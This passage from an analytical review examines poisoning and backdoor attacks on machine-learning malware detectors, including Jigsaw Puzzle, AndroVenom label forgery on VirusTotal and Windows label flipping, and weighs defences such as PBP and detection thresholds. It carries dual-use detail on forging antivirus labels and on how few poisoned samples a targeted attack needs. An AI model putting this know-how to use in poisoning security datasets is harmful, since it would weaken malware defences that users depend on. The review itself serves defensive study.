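Yang and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. One is to scan for a selective backdoor in one malware family at a time. But they point out that an attacker can split a family into smaller groups and design a separate backdoor for each. The attacker can also protect only new variants, leaving out old ones that antivirus engines already detect. The more the new variants differ from the old, the less the defender's samples of the family will help. Splitting a family takes more work, though, because each group needs its own trigger and its own poisoned apps.

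The other idea is to remove features specific to particular families, so that all malware looks more alike to the classifier. It comes from the finding that selective triggers are hard to make for families that resemble other malware, such as Cussul. But the Cussul trigger still protected 92% of Cussul apps, and MNTD failed to detect the backdoor. Removing such features might therefore make a backdoor less selective without stopping it or making it detectable.

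A classifier that relies less on any single feature might resist a small trigger. Yang and colleagues tested one such design, SecSVM, against triggers computed on a neural network. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's success rates were 0.306 for Mobisec, 0.613 for Leadbolt and 0.128 for Tencentprotect. At 0.5%, the first two rose above 0.83. Even without poisoning, SecSVM was a worse detector than the neural network, with an F1 score of 0.837 compared with 0.926.

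### Repairing a poisoned classifier

Post-training backdoor purification (*PBP*; Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove a backdoor without first establishing that one exists. The defender needs the trained neural network and a small set of clean, labelled apps, but does not need to know the trigger or the poisoning rate.

PBP starts by looking for the neurons that produce the backdoor. The suspect network stores the average and variance of the signals in each layer, recorded while it trained on clean and poisoned apps together. The defender trains a new network on the clean apps while also pushing it to reproduce those stored values. PBP picks out the 5% of neurons that this training pushes hardest to change, marks them as likely backdoor neurons, and discards the new network.

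The defender next adds a little random noise to the weights of the suspect network and trains it further on the clean apps. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights *w* in the direction that reduces the error *L*. In every second step, PBP uses

w ← w − η s ⊙ ∇L

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and *s* is −1 for the marked neurons and 1 for the rest. The marked neurons therefore move in the direction that increases the error, which disrupts what they have learned. The ordinary steps in between limit the damage to the rest of the classifier.

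Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on Jigsaw Puzzle with the same Android dataset and Kuguo as the target family. In their summary, they report that attack success fell from 100% to almost 0% with 1% of the training data. Accuracy on clean apps was between 98.5% and 98.7% before the repair.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, repair with 10% of the data | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success, repair with 1% of the data | Clean accuracy afterwards |
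|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% → 3.8% | 96.8% | 82.9% → 2.9% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 99.9% → 13.3% | 96.9% | 86.6% → 0.7% | 92.9% |
| 2% | 99.5% → 4.7% | 96.6% | 99.0% → 4.0% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 99.7% → 0.9% | 96.9% | 99.0% → 0.8% | 95.7% |

PBP removed most of the backdoor in every case, but sometimes left a noticeable part of it. With 2% or 5% of the data, the attack's remaining success rate ranged from 0.2% to 18.4%. Ordinary training on clean apps hardly helped, leaving the success rate between 82% and 100% with 10% of the data.

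The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because a model that labelled every app benign would be 90% accurate. A fall from 98.5% to 91.3% means about 3,600 more mistakes in a test set of roughly 49,300 apps, only about 4,900 of them malicious. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to benign apps that the repaired classifier labels as malware. Further training recovered some of the accuracy when they had 10% of the data. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.2%, but the attack's success rate also rose, from 3.8% to 5.7%.

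They also found Jigsaw Puzzle easier to remove than the backdoor of Severi and colleagues. On Windows files, PBP left 15–18% of triggered malware undetected, and the other repair methods they tried had almost no effect. However, a network trained without poisoning already missed 70% of the malware carrying the Windows trigger, compared with 0.01% for the Jigsaw Puzzle trigger, so less of the Windows trigger's effect came from the backdoor.

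These tests leave out the conditions that make Jigsaw Puzzle hardest to notice. Nguyen and colleagues used poisoning rates of at least 0.5%, while the original attack usually used 0.1%. They also tested only one target family and no triggers in real code. PBP works only on neural networks, but Jigsaw Puzzle can also poison a support vector machine.

The clean apps also have to be varied. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% when they included only three malware families, but fell to 0.6% with about 30. It stayed at 49% when there was only one malicious app for every 100 benign ones.

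PBP's most demanding assumption is that the defender has apps known to be free of poison. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting them from public archives such as AndroZoo and having a third party check the labels. Checking labels would not reveal a clean-label attack, because the poisoned apps are correctly labelled. If 0.1% of the available apps were poisoned, a random sample of 983, the number in their smallest test, would contain about one poisoned app on average. Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned apps in the repair data to future work.

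## False labels in Android malware data and recovery from them

Jigsaw Puzzle works even when every training label is correct, whereas Pierazzi's two studies with McFadden, Kan and Cavallaro involve some false labels. The four researchers call repair "passive recovery" when it is only a by-product of routine retraining.

### Recovery through routine retraining

In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware Classifiers*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) flipped some of the labels on apps from 2014 and used the apps to train a linear SVM, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a deep neural network. They tested the classifiers month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. Each month, they retrained each classifier by active learning on the new apps it was least certain about. For comparison, they also tracked an unpoisoned classifier.

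They measure recovery with three quantities. The tolerance margin is how far the poisoned classifier's F1 score can be below the clean one's and still count as recovered. If the margin is 0.05 and the clean classifier scores 0.70 in some month, the poisoned one must score at least 0.65. The intercept is the first month in which the poisoned classifier's score is within the margin. The recovery rate is the percentage of months from then on in which it is within the margin.

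At a margin of 0.05, the average intercept was 9 months and the average recovery rate was 70%. A classifier with those figures would catch up in September 2015 and then fall behind again in about 12 of the remaining months. The average recovery rate was 53% with a margin of 0.01 and 42% with no margin.

These measures are relative to the clean classifier, so a recovered classifier may still perform poorly. If new apps make the clean classifier worse, the poisoned one needs to improve less to count as recovered.

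The 2023 poster gives results for 16 combinations of poisoning rate and labelling budget (the share of new apps that receive labels). In these tests, McFadden and colleagues used a margin of 0.02 and covered only the 24 months of 2015 and 2016. The table shows the intercept for Drebin features, with the recovery rate in brackets.

| Labelling budget | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 8% poisoned | 16% poisoned |
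|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | month 9 (62%) | month 16 (44%) | month 21 (50%) | never |
| 4% | month 8 (82%) | month 12 (62%) | month 19 (33%) | never |
| 8% | month 7 (78%) | month 8 (71%) | month 14 (64%) | never |
| 16% | month 4 (86%) | month 10 (80%) | month 14 (82%) | month 19 (67%) |

Poisoning delayed recovery more than extra labels sped it up. When the poisoning rate and the labeling budget both rose from 2% to 16%, the intercept moved from month 9 to month 19. Extra labels also had diminishing returns. At 8% poisoning, raising the budget from 8% to 16% left the intercept at month 14.

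McFadden and colleagues kept the share of malware at 10%, which requires flipping as many malicious labels as benign ones. If the poisoning rate counts all flipped labels, then at the highest rate, 16%, about four fifths of the malware in the training data is labeled benign.

They repeated the tests with MaMaDroid features, which record how often one kind of system call follows another in an app's code. Drebin gave the higher F1 score in 96.5% of comparisons, but the MaMaDroid classifiers caught up within 24 months in all 16 settings. One of them has a recovery rate of 100% only because it caught up in month 24, the last month of the test, so a high rate means little when a classifier catches up late.

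The type of model mattered less than the poisoning rate and the labelling budget. The three models' average recovery rates in the 2024 study ranged from 65% to 73% at a margin of 0.05. The neural network did better than the SVM in 24 settings and worse in 4, and better than the random forest in 19 and worse in 8. McFadden and colleagues conclude that models with more capacity recover and perform better.

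### Who supplies the correct labels?

This kind of recovery needs a source of correct labels. McFadden and colleagues do not specify in their poster or conference slides who would provide them. In practice it would usually be an analyst, and the workload would be large. The 2024 dataset averages about 4,300 apps a month, so a budget of 8% means labelling roughly 350 a month, and a security company receives far more apps each month than the dataset includes.

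The labels in the experiment probably came from antivirus engines. The yearly totals in the 2024 study add up to 259,230 apps, the same number as in Transcendent, a dataset from an earlier paper that Pierazzi co-wrote. That dataset labels an app as malware if at least four engines flag it. If McFadden and colleagues used this dataset, their results show how a classifier recovers when the old labels are corrupt but the antivirus labels on new apps can still be trusted. They list poisoning that takes account of time as a question for future research.

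Correct labels would not make retraining safe either. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit apps designed to be selected for labelling. Even though an analyst labels these apps correctly, training on them shifts the classifier's decision boundary so that other malware gets through. Chen and colleagues call defending active learning against this an open problem. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents such an attack on active learning in general, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and exploits the rule that selects samples.

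### Forged labels from real antivirus engines

McFadden and colleagues flipped labels directly in their dataset and left attacks with real apps to later work. Lan and colleagues developed AndroVenom, a method that lets an outsider cause false labels. The attacker takes a harmless app, adds a tiny file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious, and uploads the result. The added file does nothing when the app runs. Common feature extractors ignore the part of the app that contains it, so the app's features stay the same. A classifier is then trained on the harmless app's original features with the label "malware", just as if someone had flipped the label by hand.

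Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged all of them. On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each app, though the paper's introduction gives an average of 20. In two worked examples, 22 engines flagged the app. As a control, the team uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added file caused the alarms. The team marked the 160 apps as research samples and later had VirusTotal delete them.

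They ran a larger test on their own machines, using nine Android antivirus products, to avoid polluting public data further. Each of the 19,067 modified apps they managed to install was flagged by at least one product. They report an average detection rate of 2%, which cannot be right, because one product out of nine is already 11%. They may mean an average of two products per app.

This is strong evidence against the assumption of Severi and colleagues that attackers can't control the labels because the engines are independent. Engines from different companies detect much of the same known malware, so one well-chosen file can trigger many of them at once. The detections are in a sense correct, because the app does contain a piece of malware, but a dataset builder is mistaken to take them to mean that the app is harmful.

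### What the false labels do to a classifier

Lan and colleagues poisoned the data by changing labels in their own dataset instead of uploading thousands more apps. The dataset had about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. They used the Drebin and MaMaDroid feature sets and a third, MalScan, which is based on which functions in an app call which others. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on either 0.1% or 1% of harmless apps. All figures in the table are the percentages of malware the classifiers caught at those settings.

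| Features and model | Clean, 0.1% false alarms | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Clean, 1% false alarms | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 50.1 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
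| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 |

Lan and colleagues summarise the damage as a 15% loss of performance at a poisoning rate of 1%, but none of these results matches that. At the stricter setting, the neural network lost 11.6 percentage points and the other four lost between 1.3 and 3.6. At the looser setting, no model lost more than 2 points. The neural network's results also varied widely between runs. A poisoning rate of 1% does modest harm to most of these classifiers, while a rate of 10% ruins the neural network and seriously weakens the SVM.

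The even split between malware and harmless apps may make the attack look weaker than it would be in practice. At a 1% poisoning rate, spoofed apps make up about one in 50 of the samples labelled malicious here, but would make up about one in 11 in a dataset with 10% malware.

The targeted attack needs far fewer apps. The attacker wants a classifier to flag one particular harmless app, which could damage the developer's reputation or sales. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding slightly altered copies of its feature list, labelled as malware, to the training data. The classifier learned to treat the small region of the feature space around TikTok as malicious, while its detection of actual malware hardly changed.

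When the classifiers allowed 1% false alarms, five copies, or 0.015% of the training data, worked every time on four of the five combinations of features and model, and 80% of the time on the neural network. At 0.1% false alarms, five copies worked 90% of the time with MaMaDroid and 80% with MalScan, but never on the boosted trees, which needed 100 copies to reach 80%. The SVM never flagged TikTok at that setting, even with 1,000 copies. So a company that tolerates very few false alarms would have some protection, depending on its model.

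Lan and colleagues tried one defence, Deep k-NN, which compares each training app with its nearest neighbours in the feature space and removes the app if their labels disagree with its own. Against general poisoning at a rate of 10%, it raised the neural network's detection rate by 20 points at the stricter setting but lowered the boosted trees' rate by 20 points. Against 100 copies of TikTok, it had almost no effect at a 1% false alarm rate. The copies are one another's nearest neighbours and all carry the same false label, so they pass the check. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it stopped the attack on MalScan, but the share of malware caught fell from 62.6% to about 15% or less.

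Checking app signatures would be simpler and might work better, because an attacker cannot sign a modified app with the original developer's key. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of trusted signatures. They also propose looking for apps with nearly identical features but conflicting labels, though they tested neither idea.

### Can an attacker forge labels in both directions?

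In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that AndroVenom depends on a known blind spot, so it may fail if a classifier also examines the part of the app where the attacker hides the file, and that it can only make harmless apps look malicious. (The first author is Jieshuai Yang of Nankai University, not the Limin Yang who led *Jigsaw Puzzle*.)

The first objection is fair for the general attack, and Lan and colleagues themselves recommend adding the ignored files to the features. It is weaker for the targeted attack, which worked even though the copies of TikTok already differed from the original in features that the classifier could see.

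Jieshuai Yang and colleagues designed an attack on Windows programs that needs no such blind spot. It works because an antivirus engine may rely on a few short pieces of a file, while a machine-learning model uses features of the whole file. A small change to those pieces can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while leaving the model's features almost the same. The attacker can remove the pieces an engine recognises from malware, or add such pieces to harmless software.

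They tested this with 13 antivirus engines and eight classifiers that use six kinds of features. Their targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. For each target, they added up to 100 nearly identical copies with the false label to the training data. With 100 copies per target, or 0.06% of the training data, the classifiers misjudged 92.08% of the original programs on average. With about five copies per target, the classifiers misjudged 56.25%. The average F1 score on ordinary programs fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

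The 0.06% figure is for one target, and Jieshuai Yang and colleagues poisoned the data for all 60 targets at once, which brought the total to 3.7%. They assume that the copies reach the training data, and they did not test whether removing near-duplicates would catch them. They tested six defences, which look for statistical oddities or limit the influence of any one part of the data. Under the strongest, which filters samples by the model's training error, the attack's average success rate was still 82.14%.

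Their answer to the second objection holds only partly. In the laboratory, they made malware look benign to all 13 engines. On VirusTotal, the same kind of change reduced the average number of engines flagging their 30 malicious programs from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a benign label. The 30 harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9. Both teams have therefore shown that an outsider can get harmless software labelled as malware on VirusTotal, but neither has shown that an outsider can get malware labelled as benign there.

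### Thresholds chosen for accuracy and thresholds that resist forgery

Pierazzi's most recent paper on the subject recommends requiring fewer engines to agree, although a dataset builder might respond to false labels by requiring more. Its reasons are unrelated to attackers. Chow and colleagues examined why five classifiers all scored higher on one Android dataset, APIGraph, than on another, Transcendent, although both cover 2014 to 2018. One difference is the VirusTotal threshold, which is 15 for APIGraph and 4 for Transcendent. They suspected that malware that meets a high threshold is also easier for a classifier to detect.

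To test this, they rebuilt both datasets with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15. They summarised each classifier's monthly F1 scores as the area under time (AUT), which ranges from 0 to 1. For HCC, the classifier they discuss in most detail, the AUT on APIGraph was 0.84 with the original data, 0.83 with a threshold of 4, and 0.77 with a threshold of 2. The gap was wider in the last 18 months, when the values were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68.

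The threshold made no statistically significant difference on Transcendent, where the AUT was 0.46 with the original data, 0.45 with a threshold of 2 and 0.50 with a threshold of 15. The threshold can change a classifier's measured performance, but it explains only a small part of the gap between the two datasets. Chow and colleagues identify other causes, including that most of APIGraph's malware comes from a different source than its harmless apps, so a classifier can score well by learning where an app came from.

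They recommend a threshold of two. Even a threshold of four excludes most of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags, so a lower one gives a fuller picture of the malware in circulation. They do not recommend one because earlier research found that labels need at least two detections to be reasonably stable. Only 7 of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed used a threshold of two.

Chow and colleagues study how apps change naturally over time and explicitly exclude attacks. Together with the forgery results, their recommendation suggests that the threshold that best represents real malware may also make labels easiest to forge, though none of these papers tests this. Two alarms are enough for a false malware label, and AndroVenom produced 13 on average. A threshold of 15 would have kept many of those apps out of the malware set, but not the versions that 22 engines flagged, and the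 Windows attack averaged 25.9 alarms. Raising the threshold would therefore discard a lot of real malware and still not keep out a determined forger.

A low threshold also makes it harder for an attacker to keep real malware out of a training set. The attacker doesn't need to get the malware labeled benign, because dataset builders usually discard apps with too many detections to count as benign but fewer than the threshold. With a threshold of 15, the attacker only has to bring the number of detections down to 14, but with a threshold of two, it has to fall to one.
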